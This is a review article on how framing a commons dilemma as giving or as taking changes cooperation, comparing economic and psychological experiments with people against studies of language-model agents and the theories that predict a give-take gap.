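# How framing changes cooperation in commons dilemmas: people and language agents compared

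## The same dilemma posed as giving or as taking

In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. A village that needs volunteers to repair its dyke faces one, and so does a fishing fleet that must limit its catch so the stock can recover. The fleet's problem is also a commons dilemma, which is a social dilemma over a shared resource that overuse can damage or exhaust.

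Economists and psychologists study commons dilemmas with games played for small sums of money, and they can pose the same game in two ways. In the give-some frame, players start with private tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pool. In the take-some frame, the tokens start in the pool and players decide how many to withdraw. When the payoffs are identical, a player who cared only about money would have no reason to treat the two versions differently. People still often cooperate at different rates in the two frames, though the direction of the difference varies between studies.

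Researchers now also present social dilemmas to language agents. A language agent is a large language model that receives a situation in text and whose output a program carries out as a decision. Comparing the giving and taking versions of a dilemma helps test whether a model has a cooperative disposition, meaning a tendency to cooperate that persists when only the description of the situation changes.

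### Where the two frames come from

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, reviewed the experiments of the preceding decade and described the two games from which the frames take their names. He defined a social dilemma by two inequalities. Suppose that each of N players either cooperates or defects. Write D(m) for a defector's payoff when m players cooperate, and C(m) for a cooperator's payoff when m players, that one included, cooperate. The game is a social dilemma if

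D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N).

A player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.

The best-known case is the common pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the tragedy of the commons. Dawes gave a numerical example in which ten herdsmen each graze one 1,000-pound bull. If one herdsman adds a second bull, the grass gets thinner and every animal weighs only 900 pounds. He now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the other nine herdsmen lose 100 pounds each and the total weight of cattle on the pasture falls by 100 pounds.

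In the take-some game, three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3, but each player, including the holder, is then fined $1. Everyone earns $1 if all three choose blue and nothing if all three choose red, but a player always gains $1 by switching from blue to red. In the give-some game, five players each choose between keeping $8 and having the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Each player earns $12 if everybody gives and $8 if everybody keeps, but a player always earns $8 more by keeping than by giving.

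Both games are social dilemmas, but they differ in group size and in the price of cooperating. A player who holds up red gains $1 and costs the others $2, while a player who keeps the $8 gains $8 and costs the others $12. If people cooperated more in one game, nobody could tell whether the framing or the payoffs caused the difference. Testing the frame requires two versions with the same payoffs throughout.

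### One set of payoffs, two descriptions

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, built two versions of the same dilemma, Provision (giving) and Maintenance (taking). Each group has four players and 80 tokens. Every token in the pool at the end pays 0.4 money units to each player, no matter who put it or left it there. Every token in a private account pays 1 unit to its owner only.

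In the give-some frame each player starts with 20 tokens and the pool is empty. A player who gives c tokens earns

20 − c + 0.4 × (all tokens given).

In the take-some frame the players start with nothing and the pool holds all 80 tokens. Each may withdraw up to 20. A player who takes w tokens earns

w + 0.4 × (80 − all tokens taken).

These are the same game because each gift matches a withdrawal that leads to the same final allocation. Giving c tokens leaves a player holding 20 − c, and so does taking w = 20 − c. Replacing w with 20 − c for all four players turns the take-some formula into the give-some formula. The first term becomes 20 − c. The total taken becomes 80 minus the total given, so the bracket, 80 minus the total taken, becomes the total given. The equivalence requires the cap of 20 on withdrawals, because without it one player could empty the pool alone, which no player in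 the give-some frame can do.

A few cases show how the payoffs run.

| What one player does | What the other three do | Tokens in the pool at the end | The player earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives 20, or takes 0 | give 20 each, or take 0 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| gives 0, or takes 20 | give 20 each, or take 0 | 60 | 44 | 24 |
| gives 8, or takes 12 | give 10 each, or take 10 | 38 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
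| gives 20, or takes 0 | give 0, or take 20 each | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| gives 0, or takes 20 | give 0, or take 20 each | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Each player earns 20 if nobody cooperates and 32 if everybody does. A player who moves one token from a private account to the pool gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the other three players gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. This is true however much the others give. A player who cares only about money therefore gives nothing in the giving version and takes all 20 in the taking version. Economists use the term "free rider" for someone who does this regardless of what the others do. A four-player game of this kind is a dilemma only if the return per token is between a quarter and 1. At 1 or more, players would have no temptation to free ride, and below a quarter, the group would gain nothing from the pool.

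The two versions have the same payoffs but differ in other ways. Leaving the tokens where they start is free riding in the give-some frame and full cooperation in the take-some frame. An answer of 20 is the most generous choice the rules allow in the give-some frame and the most selfish in the take-some frame. Before playing, participants in Gächter and colleagues' study completed a comprehension test worded for their own version. The test guards against gross misunderstanding but cannot remove these differences, which are part of what giving and taking mean.

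### Four changes that all go by the name of framing

In this literature, "framing" refers to at least four different manipulations, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Changing the direction of the action from giving to taking normally also changes where the tokens start.

A gain-loss frame changes how the instructions describe an action's outcome but leaves the action the same. In *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons* (Isaksen, Brekke and Richter, 2018), each member of a four-person group divided 60 tokens between account A, which benefits the group, and account B, which benefits only its owner. Some players read that they would gain 20 units for each token another member put into A, and they received a fixed payment of 400 units. Others read that they would lose 20 units for each token another member put into B, and they received a fixed payment of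 4,000 units. The payoffs are the same in both versions because the 3,600-unit difference in fixed payments equals what a player would gain if the other three put all their tokens into A. In both versions, players divide their tokens between the same two accounts, and nobody takes anything out of a pool.

Researchers have not always kept these two changes apart. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, use the term "valence framing" for presenting the same information positively or negatively, but then illustrate it with the move from giving to taking. They list a well-known 1995 experiment by James Andreoni among the comparisons of giving with taking, although the action stays the same in his design, which Isaksen and colleagues repeated with accounts A and B. The confusion matters in practice because a take-some game whose instructions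 emphasize how withdrawals hurt the other players changes both things at once. Cox (2015), in *Decomposing the effects of negative framing in linear public goods games*, and Cartwright and Ramalingam, in *Framing effects in public good games*, avoided this by varying the action separately from the description of its effects.

A label frame changes the name or story of a game but not its actions or payoffs. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested four versions of a three-player game, in which players either gave or took, under either a neutral name or the German for "community experiment". Labels for language models often include more than a name. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, wrote a cooperative version of a public goods game in which the model is one of four "teammates" and a competitive version in which it faces "rivals". The competitive version also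 ends with an instruction to maximise one's own earnings, so a model that gives less may simply be following that instruction.

The default is a pre-filled number that the player may change. It is separate from the direction of the action, because an experimenter can pre-fill a 0 or a 20 in either frame, or leave the box empty in both. The two are easy to confuse because the starting state in the take-some frame is already cooperative. In a public goods game with people, Cappelletti, Mittone and Ploner (2014), in *Are default contributions sticky?*, found that participants chose a suggested contribution significantly more often when it was presented as the default. Most participants in Piovesan (2015), in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, did not adopt the default numbers, though the numbers still shifted the strategies they stated.

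Default values can strongly influence language models' answers, depending on how the prompt describes them. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) pre-filled an extraction of 18 tokens in a resource game. Llama 3.3 gave that answer a probability of 0.99 when the prompt described the value as pre-selected but open to change, and 0.00 when the prompt described it as shown by default and added "select whatever number you prefer". If only one version of a giving-versus-taking comparison contains an example answer or a pre-filled value, the effect of that number could be mistaken for an effect of the frame.

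### Why a fishery is a different game

A public goods game and a simulated fishery usually differ in their incentives as well as in whether players give or take, so a difference in cooperation between them can't be attributed to framing alone. Dawes distinguished "uniform" games, in which a cooperator gives up the same amount however many others cooperate, from "variable" games, in which players draw on a pool that replenishes itself. The example with 80 tokens is uniform. If each player gives all or nothing and m players cooperate, a defector earns 20 + 8m and a cooperator earns 8m, so the difference is 20 whatever the value of m.

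This pattern doesn't hold when the resource regrows. The common-pool game in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) has a rate of regeneration, a maximum capacity and a collapse threshold, and a stock that falls below the threshold stays depleted. The value of a unit left in the pool therefore depends on how much else is left and on how the game continues. A purely selfish player with a long enough horizon may take less now to protect his own later harvests. The game with 80 tokens gives him no reason to do so, because it is played only once.

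Even without regrowth, a common resource tends to bring rivalry. In the resource game that Isaksen and colleagues ran, each of four players has 60 tokens and earns 40 units for every token not used for harvesting. Each token used for harvesting earns 240 units minus the total number of tokens the four players use that way. One player's restraint therefore raises the return on everyone else's harvest, and the players who harvest most collect most of the benefit. In the selfish equilibrium, each player uses 40 tokens for harvesting and earns 4,000 units. The best outcome for the group is 25 tokens each, which earns each player 4,900. If nobody harvests, each player earns only 2,400. Complete restraint is therefore a mistake in this game, and the share of tokens held back does not measure cooperation as it does in the game with 80 tokens, where leaving more in the pool is always better for the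 group.

The effect of wording also depends on the game's incentives. Isaksen and colleagues found that describing benefits to others, rather than harms to them, raised cooperation in their linear public goods game. They found no significant effect in the resource game or in a public goods game with diminishing returns.

Unlike the linear game, a threshold game can give a selfish player a reason to contribute. In the version used by Montero-Porras and colleagues, four players with 30 tokens each must together contribute 60, or the contributions are lost. A player who expects the others to contribute 45 has a selfish reason to add the missing 15, because those tokens decide whether the good is provided. He has no such reason if he expects them to contribute only 10, since even all 30 of his tokens would leave the group short. The players' problem is therefore largely one of coordination. Montero-Porras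 and colleagues also included an extraction game, but they warn that the two games differ in the direction of the action, the shape of the payoffs and the motive in play, so no difference between them can be attributed to one of these alone.

### How a language model plays

A language agent plays such a game through text. A program sends the model a prompt with the rules and a request for a decision, extracts a number from the reply, calculates the payoffs and, in a repeated game, adds the results to the next prompt. Teo used the give-some frame with the numbers from the example above, four players with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, over ten rounds. Teo's prompt ends by asking for the amount alone on the last line, after the word "ANSWER". In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), the model must return a structured record with one field for its reasoning and another for a whole number from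 0 to 10. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) contain the rules, the agent's own history and anonymised information about the other agents, but no hint about what the agent should aim for.

The way a program handles unreadable replies can affect the results. In a punishment stage that Teo added to the game, the program recorded unreadable replies as zero. If it had done the same with tokens in both frames, an unreadable reply would have counted as free riding in the give-some frame and as perfect restraint in the take-some frame.

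A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws from these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce an answer of 10 tokens on one run and 20 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives the answer 10 a probability of 0.6 and the answer 20 a probability of 0.4 at a temperature of 1, these become about 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.1. At temperatures close to zero, the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time.

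Experimenters therefore run the same prompt many times and average the results. Even so, a hundred runs of one model represent a hundred people poorly. Teo matched the size of a human sample, with 24 groups of four agents for each combination of settings. He found that a higher temperature widened the spread around a single typical answer but did not produce the mixture of different types that human groups contain. More runs make the estimate for that model and prompt more precise, but they provide little evidence about other models or prompts.

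Some studies avoid repeated sampling. Montero-Porras and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible answers directly from the model's output, which gives the whole distribution in one pass. This works only where the provider reveals these probabilities, and they had to switch off the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

### The give-take gap

Cooperation is the share of the maximum tokens that a player gives in the give-some frame or leaves in the pool in the take-some frame, which puts both decisions on the same scale. With 20 tokens per player, cooperation is c/20 for a gift of c tokens and (20 − w)/20 for a withdrawal of w tokens. The give-take gap is cooperation in the give-some frame minus cooperation in the take-some frame, so it is positive when people or models cooperate more by giving.

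Suppose that players give 9 tokens on average in one version and withdraw 13 in the other. Cooperation is 45% when they give and 35% when they take, a gap of 10 percentage points. An author could also report that cooperation was 22% lower when players took, because 35 is 22% less than 45. Studies use both measures, and the relative figure always looks larger.

An agent can also show a gap without responding to the dilemma. One that answers 15 to every question about tokens gives 75% in the giving frame and leaves 25% in the taking frame, a gap of +50 points that comes only from repeating the same number. An agent that always answers 10 shows no gap, and neither does one that picks numbers at random, though neither has shown a steady inclination to cooperate.

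## What different theories predict about the two frames

Theories of cooperation make different predictions about whether the give-take gap exists and which sign it has. In the 80-token game, a token in the pool rather than in a private account lowers its holder's payoff by 0.6 units and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2 units. Most of the theories' predictions follow from these two numbers.

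### Payoffs and beliefs

A player who cares only about his own earnings free rides in both frames, so self-interest predicts no gap between them. Concern for others raises cooperation but also predicts no gap. Suppose a player values each unit the others earn at a fraction *a* of a unit of his own. A token in the pool costs him 0.6 and earns the others 1.2, which he values at 1.2*a*, so he cooperates if *a* is above 0.5, wherever the token started.

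In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, players dislike earning more than others and dislike earning less at least as much. If the other three players each end up with 10 tokens in the pool and a player has fewer there, one more token in the pool costs him 0.6 and narrows his lead over each of them by 1. If he puts a weight above 0.6 on his lead, he matches their 10 and stops there, because any more would leave him earning less than they do. This makes him a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates more the more others do. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022) point out in *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* that the inequalities are identical in the two versions, so this model also predicts identical behaviour unless the dislike of inequality itself changes with the frame.

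The same result holds for standard theories of reciprocity, in which players reward kindness and punish unkindness. These theories measure kindness from the midpoint between the least and the most that one player can do for another. That midpoint is 10 tokens in both versions.

Beliefs can still produce a gap. A conditional cooperator who expects the others to contribute 12 tokens in the give-some frame but leave only 8 in the take-some frame will cooperate less in the take-some frame, although his preferences are the same in both. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, 2006) explains framing effects by proposing that frames change beliefs and beliefs change motives. One such motive is guilt aversion, a dislike of contributing less than one thinks the others expect. If guilt lowers a player's utility by more than 0.6 per missing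 token, he contributes whatever he thinks the others expect of him. He then cooperates more in the frame where he thinks they expect more, but the theory does not specify which frame that is.

An experimenter can remove part of this explanation by asking players how much they would cooperate at each possible average level of cooperation by the others. If their answers still differed between the two frames, that would count against fixed preferences over payoffs and against standard reciprocity. It would not rule out guilt aversion, because the frame might still change what players think the others expect in return.

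### Warm glow and cold prickle

In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, Andreoni (1995) found that players contributed about twice as much when the instructions described benefits to others as when they described harms. Concern for others' payoffs alone could not produce that difference, so he explained it by how people feel about their own actions. Warm glow is the satisfaction of doing good, and cold prickle is the discomfort of doing harm. Andreoni proposed that warm glow is stronger, so that helping others pleases people more than refraining from harm does.

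Suppose a player gets a warm glow worth *w* from giving a token and a cold prickle worth *p* from taking one. A player with no other concern for the group gives if *w* is above 0.6 and leaves tokens in the pool if *p* is above 0.6. If *w* is larger than *p* for everyone, some players will have a *w* above 0.6 and a *p* below it. These players cooperate only in the give frame, so the gap is positive.

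This derivation requires the cold prickle. In Andreoni's 1990 formula for warm glow, a player's satisfaction depends on his private consumption, the total public good and his own contribution. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, note that all three are functions of monetary outcomes. If a token left in the pool counts as a contribution, the formula makes the same prediction in both frames.

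Applying the theory to giving and taking also requires an assumption about how players see tokens they leave alone. If players regard leaving tokens for the others as a gift, they may feel the same warm glow in both frames. In Andreoni's experiment, nobody took tokens from a pool, and only the description of the two accounts changed. He compared this change to moving players' starting point, but he also criticised earlier experiments for telling people to "give some" or "take some", because those words are not neutral.

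A reliably negative gap would contradict the warm-glow theory. A positive gap would be hard to attribute to warm glow if it stayed the same size when the take-some instructions described only the benefits of the remaining tokens.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can lead to the opposite prediction. Giving a token lowers a player's earnings by 0.6, and taking one raises them by 0.6. McCusker and Carnevale (1995) compared the two kinds of dilemma on this basis in *Framing in Resource Dilemmas*, arguing that equivalent outcomes can involve different frames of reference.

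Suppose that a player's own losses count double. Giving a token then feels like a loss of 1.2, and the others' gain of 1.2 is worth 1.2*a* to him, so he gives only if *a* is above 1. Taking a token is still a gain of 0.6, and the others' loss of 1.2 feels like a loss of 1.2*a* to him, so he leaves the token if *a* is above 0.5. He must care twice as much about the others to give a token as to leave one. Anyone with *a* between 0.5 and 1 cooperates only in the take-some frame, so the gap is negative.

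The gap widens if the player also counts the others' losses double. Taking a token then does harm worth 2.4*a*, so the player leaves it if *a* is above 0.25, while the threshold for giving stays at 1.

| How the player weighs losses | Gives a token if *a* is above | Leaves a token if *a* is above | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Own losses count double | 1 | 0.5 | negative |
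| Others' losses count double | 0.5 | 0.25 | negative |
| Both count double | 1 | 0.25 | negative |
| Others' losses count half | 0.5 | 1 | positive |

The last row, like Andreoni's assumption, gives harm to others less weight than an equal benefit to them. If a player who weighed others' outcomes this way also gave double weight to his own losses, both conditions would be *a* above 1 and the gap would disappear. Both weightings could therefore be present even if an experiment finds no gap.

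The negative sign also depends on the player judging his own token in isolation. It can reverse if he compares his total earnings with what he would earn if nobody moved any tokens, which is 20 units in the give-some frame. If the others give 10 tokens each, his earnings rise to 32, and they fall back only to 20 if he gives all of his own. His contribution only reduces a gain, so the earnings he gives up count once, and he gives if *a* is above 0.5.

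In the take-some frame, the starting position is worth 32 units to him because the pool is full. If the others withdraw 10 tokens each, his payoff falls to 20. Each token he takes recovers 0.6 units of that loss. Recovering a loss counts double, so he leaves tokens in the pool only if *a* is above 1. The same double weight on his own losses now predicts a positive gap.

Loss aversion makes a definite prediction only once the experimenter specifies the reference point and what players expect of each other. But whichever frame produces more cooperation, the difference should be larger among people who are also strongly loss-averse when they choose between gambles. If the difference were just as large among people who weigh gains and losses equally, that would count against loss aversion as the explanation.

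### Who owns the tokens

Players may also infer who owns the tokens from where the tokens start. Tokens in a private account look like personal property, so giving them away seems generous rather than obligatory, whereas taking tokens from a pool may seem to require a justification because they look like common property. If so, people should cooperate more in the take-some frame, which would make the gap negative.

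*Mine or ours?* (2022) reports a classroom experiment that supports the first step of this argument. It used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum with another who has no say. Participants gave an average of 35% when the instructions framed the task as generosity and 52% when the instructions framed it as distribution. The instructions also changed who participants thought was entitled to the money. But nobody in this experiment took money from a pool, and the wording may have changed more than the sense of ownership.

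Dictator games in which the money starts with the recipient come closer to comparing giving with taking. According to Capraro and colleagues, some experiments found more generosity when the dictator could take from the recipient, while several others did not. Even a consistent result would not show whether the same holds for a shared pool, because the recipient's money has a clearer owner than tokens that belong to the group.

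The take-some instructions can suggest private ownership too. If each of four players may withdraw up to 20 of 80 tokens, the limit can look like a personal allowance. A player who reads it that way has no reason to feel that he is taking anything from the others.

Ownership and loss aversion can both predict a negative gap. An experiment could separate them by having players earn their tokens through work before all the tokens go into the pool. The starting position would not change, so loss-averse players should behave as before, but players guided by ownership should feel freer to withdraw what they had earned. If earning the tokens made no difference, that would be evidence against the ownership explanation.

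### Revealed altruism

The theory of revealed altruism concerns how people respond to what others have done. *Revealed Altruism* (Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj, 2008) starts from a two-player game in which the first player's choice determines which payoffs the second can reach. In the paper, one set of payoffs is more generous than another if, roughly, it raises what the second player can earn by at least as much as it raises what the first can earn.

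Two axioms then connect generosity to preferences. Axiom R holds that a more generous choice by the first player makes the second player more altruistic, meaning willing to pay more to raise the other's income. Axiom S holds that this response is stronger when the first player overturns the status quo than when he upholds it, and weakest when he has no choice. Cox, Servátka and Vadovič (2012) point out that law and culture similarly distinguish between acts and omissions.

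Gächter and colleagues applied the axioms to the 80-token game. If the other three players each end with 10 tokens in the pool, then in the give-some frame each started with zero there and gave 10, while in the take-some frame each started with 20 there and took 10. The fourth player faces the same possible payoffs either way, but the others have been generous in the first case and have withdrawn generosity in the second. Under Axiom S, he is therefore at least as altruistic when the others have given as when they have taken, which implies a gap of zero or more.

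Gächter and colleagues write a player's utility as his earnings minus a penalty for each token he falls short of the others' average. He matches the others if the penalty is above 0.6 per token and free rides if it is below, so only players whose penalty crosses 0.6 when the frame changes contribute to the gap between the frames. A player whose penalty is 0.8 in the give-some frame and 0.5 in the take-some frame is a conditional cooperator in the first and a free rider in the second. Someone at 0.9 and 0.7 matches the others in both, and someone at 0.4 and 0.2 free rides in both.

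This prediction is about how players respond when they know what others have done. When everyone chooses at once, players respond to what they expect others to do, so a difference in beliefs could strengthen the gap or cancel it. In a cleaner test, a computer would draw the other players' contributions at random. Nobody would then have acted generously or selfishly, so the asymmetry in Axiom S would not apply and the gap should vanish. Warm glow would still predict a gap, because the player's own decision would still help or harm people. Gächter and colleagues judge that revealed altruism comes closest to explaining their findings, though it does not fit all of them.

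### Appropriate behaviour and the language of choice

The political scientist James March proposed that people often decide by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this. He called this the logic of appropriateness, in contrast to a logic of consequences, in which people compare outcomes. Weber, Kopelman and Messick applied the logic of appropriateness to games of this kind in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*. In their account, a player recognises the situation by its resemblance to familiar ones, and the situation then suggests a rule for how to act. The player's identity, including roles and personal history, affects what the player recognises.

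This does not imply that either frame will consistently produce more cooperation. The give-some frame may remind one player of a charity appeal, where a small gift is enough, and another of a membership fee, where everyone should pay in full. The take-some frame may remind players of a water shortage or a withdrawal from a savings account. Weber and colleagues give the equal division of resources as an example of a habitual rule. In the take-some frame, four players who divide a pool of 80 tokens equally take 20 each, which is complete free riding. In the give-some frame, the tokens are already equally divided, so it is unclear how much the rule requires players to give.

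Weber and colleagues object that rational choice theorists have to write a new utility function for each departure from selfishness. A similar objection applies to their own framework if researchers decide what situation the players recognised only after seeing the players' choices. To make a prediction in advance, researchers could ask one group of people what each description resembles and what one ought to do, then use the answers to predict another group's choices. The explanation would fail if the answers did not predict the gap in cooperation between the two frames. Weber and colleagues also expect calculation to matter more when the setting is less social and the economic structure is prominent, so the gap should shrink if players see a clear table of payoffs.

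People with language-based preferences care directly about how an action is described. In the formal version that Capraro and colleagues review, a player's utility depends on a complete description of the situation in a chosen language. This description may include the actions, the outcomes and the players' beliefs. "I gave nothing" and "I took everything" can therefore have different utilities even when the final allocation is the same.

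A related model by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber adds a term for how socially appropriate an action is to the value of the money. In the 80-token game, a player who cooperates fully instead of free riding gives up 12 units. Suppose, for illustration, that people rate giving everything at 1 and giving nothing at −0.2, a difference of 1.2. The player then gives if a full point of appropriateness is worth more than 10 units to him. If people rate leaving everything at 0.7 and taking everything at −0.8, the difference is 1.5, and he leaves the tokens if a point is worth more than 8 units. The model therefore predicts less cooperation in the giving frame, a negative gap, even though giving everything has the highest rating, because the choice depends on the difference between the options within each frame.

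Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, tried to measure this value before looking at behaviour. They gave the language model GPT-4 the instructions from 61 dictator-game conditions and had it estimate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how positively people in the country concerned would rate keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. They hypothesised that people share more when the generous options score higher relative to keeping everything, and the scores helped to explain behaviour that the monetary outcomes alone did not. Researchers could rate the options in a give-some and a take-some game in the same way to predict which frame will produce more cooperation.

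Another way to test these theories is to change the verb without changing where the tokens start. Van Dijk and Wilke (2000), in *Decision-induced focusing in social dilemmas*, distinguished give-some, keep-some, take-some and leave-some decisions, and proposed that the way people make the decision directs their attention. The tokens start in the private account whether people decide how much to give or how much to keep, and in the pool whether they decide how much to take or how much to leave. If ownership and loss aversion depend only on where the tokens start, they predict no difference within either pair, whereas language-based preferences allow one. If only the starting place affected cooperation and the verb never did, there would be little reason to attribute the gap between the two frames to language.

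### Four accounts of a language agent

These theories are about people who earn money and respond to one another. A language agent might show the pattern one of them predicts, but for a different reason. At least four explanations of its decisions are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

The agent may continue the text as people would. Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it written by people, so a description of a dilemma may lead the agent to the kind of decision that usually follows such a description. If so, the difference in cooperation between the two frames should have the same sign and roughly the same size as it does for people given the same wording, and repeated runs should include free riders as well as cooperators. The strongest test is a wording that researchers first try on people after the model's training has ended, since the model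 can't have read the results.

A second possibility is that the model follows the norms that the wording brings to mind. This account predicts that it will cooperate more than people do wherever a norm is widely praised but often broken. The gap should follow ratings of appropriateness, and those ratings should come from people. If the same model supplies both the ratings and the decisions, agreement between them may show only that the model is consistent with itself.

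Developers also train models to be helpful assistants, and a model may extend this helpfulness to the other players. Cooperation should then be high in both frames and the gap small, or negative if training has made the model especially reluctant to cause harm. But helping the other players can conflict with helping the user. If the user is one of the four players and asks the model to earn as much as possible for him, a helpful model may free ride. Researchers could test whether cooperation depends on whom the agent acts for by changing only that and keeping the rules and payoffs the same.

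Finally, the agent may compute the payoffs and choose the action that best serves a goal. It then behaves the same way in both frames, whatever the goal. An agent that maximises its own earnings free rides in both, and one that maximises the group's total cooperates fully in both. Changing the return per token can reveal this kind of calculation. If each pooled token returns 0.2 units to each player instead of 0.4, the four players earn 0.8 units in total from it, less than the 1 unit it earns in a private account. An agent that maximises the group's total should then stop cooperating at once.

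| What drives the decision | Give-some against take-some, same payoffs | New verb, same payoffs | Return per token cut from 0.4 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing text as people would | a gap like the human one, with similarly varied choices | changes as people's choices do | changes as people's choices do |
| Norms that the wording calls up | a gap that follows ratings of appropriateness | changes with the ratings | changes only if the norm depends on efficiency |
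| Helpfulness toward the other players | high cooperation, with a small or negative gap | little change | may stay high, since the others still gain |
| Computing the group's total payoff | full cooperation and no gap | no change | falls to zero |
| Computing its own payoff | no cooperation and no gap | no change | stays at zero |

A single comparison of giving and taking cannot distinguish all of these theories. Full cooperation in both frames is consistent with either helpfulness or a calculation of the group's total, and the two predict different behavior only when the payoffs change. An agent that already cooperates as much as the rules allow may also be sensitive to wording without showing any gap between the frames. Lowering the agent's own payoff from cooperating until some of its answers fall below the maximum would make it possible for a framing effect to appear.

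The accounts also differ on whether an agent's disposition to cooperate should persist when the wording changes but the payoffs do not. An agent that continues human text or follows the norms in a prompt may cooperate a great deal, but its cooperation should change with the description. An agent that is helpful toward the other players, or has a settled aim of raising the group's total, should remain cooperative.

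## Experiments comparing how much people give with how much they leave

Some experiments with people have found more cooperation when participants give, others have found more when they leave, and many have found no difference. Social psychologists made the early comparisons in the 1980s, and in one of the best known, people cooperated more by leaving tokens than by giving them. Economists began studying the question in the 1990s, and in their best-known experiment people cooperated more by giving. The experiments differ in group size, payoffs, feedback and repetition, which affects how strong a conclusion each result supports.

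### The social psychologists' experiments

In 1986, Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer asked some of their 88 undergraduate participants to decide whether to contribute to a common resource pool, and the others whether to take from it. Students kept more for themselves in the give-some frame, so the gap was negative. Brewer and Kramer also varied group size and the students' sense of social identity, which made eight combinations of conditions with only about eleven students in each. Group size made no difference in the take-some frame, but in the give-some frame students in large groups kept more than students in small ones.

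McCusker and Carnevale (1995) found a gap in the same direction, again with equivalent outcomes in the two frames. Rutte, Wilke and Messick (1987) found no significant difference in a game with a single decision, and neither did Fleishman (1988) in a game that the same group played repeatedly. De Dreu and McCusker (1997), in *Gain-Loss Frames and Cooperation in Two-Person Social Dilemmas*, cited these two null results as evidence that repetition alone does not explain why findings differ.

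De Dreu and McCusker also listed the earlier social dilemma experiments by result. They call giving the "loss" frame, because the giver parts with something, and taking the "gain" frame. Three of the listed experiments found less cooperation in the loss frame, five found no relation and three found more. The list covers gain-loss frames in general, so some of the eleven may not compare giving with taking. These terms can be confused with those economists use. Andreoni's "negative" frame describes harm to others, which he likened to taking, whereas De Dreu and McCusker's "loss" frame refers to giving.

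Brewer and Kramer designed the giving and leaving versions of their experiment to have equivalent payoffs, and so did McCusker and Carnevale. But the usual laboratory commons of the period had no giving version with matching payoffs. In the standard procedure, which Hine (1990) describes in *The Commons Dilemma*, a group harvests points from a pool that regrows after each round, usually for about ten rounds. The experimenter asks players both to harvest as much as they can and to make the pool last as long as possible. Leaving points in such a pool is partly an investment in one's own later harvests, and the experimenter has already asked for some restraint.

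Andreoni had two objections to the psychologists' work besides the words "give some" and "take some". First, many of the games paid out only if contributions reached a threshold. This can give selfish players a reason to cooperate in either frame, which makes a difference between the frames harder to detect. Second, many of the experimenters gave players false feedback about what the others had chosen. He was referring to six studies, including those by Brewer and Kramer, Rutte and colleagues, and Fleishman, but he does not say which used thresholds and which used false feedback. Fleishman did treat the behaviour of others as a second experimental variable, which requires some control over what players are told about it.

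In 1987, Rutte, Wilke and Messick published another experiment, on scarcity rather than framing, that shows how invented feedback works. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) describes the procedure. Participants believed that they were fifth of six people harvesting in turn from a pool. The experimenters showed them invented harvests in which the first four people had taken 20 guilders in total. The pool had held either 35 guilders, which made the four look restrained, or 25, which made them look greedy. Participants who thought the four had known the size of the pool followed their example, taking less after apparent restraint and more after apparent greed than participants who thought the four had not known.

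Invented feedback lets an experimenter hold the others' behaviour constant, but it also prevents a small difference between frames from growing. Suppose each player contributes 80% of what the others averaged in the previous round, plus 2 tokens in the give-some frame or 1 token in the take-some frame. If the experimenter tells everyone that the others averaged 10 tokens, players give 10 in one frame and leave 9 in the other. In real groups, each round's contributions affect the next, so the difference grows. Contributions settle at 10 tokens in the give-some frame, where *c* = 0.8*c* + 2, and at 5 tokens in the take-some frame, where *c* = 0.8*c* + 1. The same players would therefore show a gap of 1 token with invented feedback and 5 tokens in real groups. A null result with invented feedback does not show that real groups would end up at the same level in both frames.

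Framing had a minor place in this literature. Hine statistically combined the results of more than 20 years of commons research and listed the influences on cooperation that were especially robust, including communication, group size, moral appeals and feedback about the state of the pool. He discussed decision framing in a short section but did not put it on the list. Twelve years later, Kopelman and colleagues called the early framing results "inconsistent and puzzling". They did not doubt that framing effects occur, but saw no agreement on the cause.

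### Whose pool it is

Van Dijk and Wilke suspected that the implied ownership of the units mattered more than the difference between giving and taking. Their 1997 experiment, which Kopelman and colleagues summarise, varied the two separately in groups of four. Some participants could harvest up to 20 units from a common pool of 80, while others could harvest as much as they wished from their own pool of 20. The limit was 20 units either way, but people took more from their own pool. In the giving version, participants could contribute up to 20 units, either from their own property or from a common pool of 80, and ownership made no difference. Van Dijk and Wilke suggested that people think about the effect on others when they take from a common pool, and also when they are asked to contribute to a shared good, whoever owns the units.

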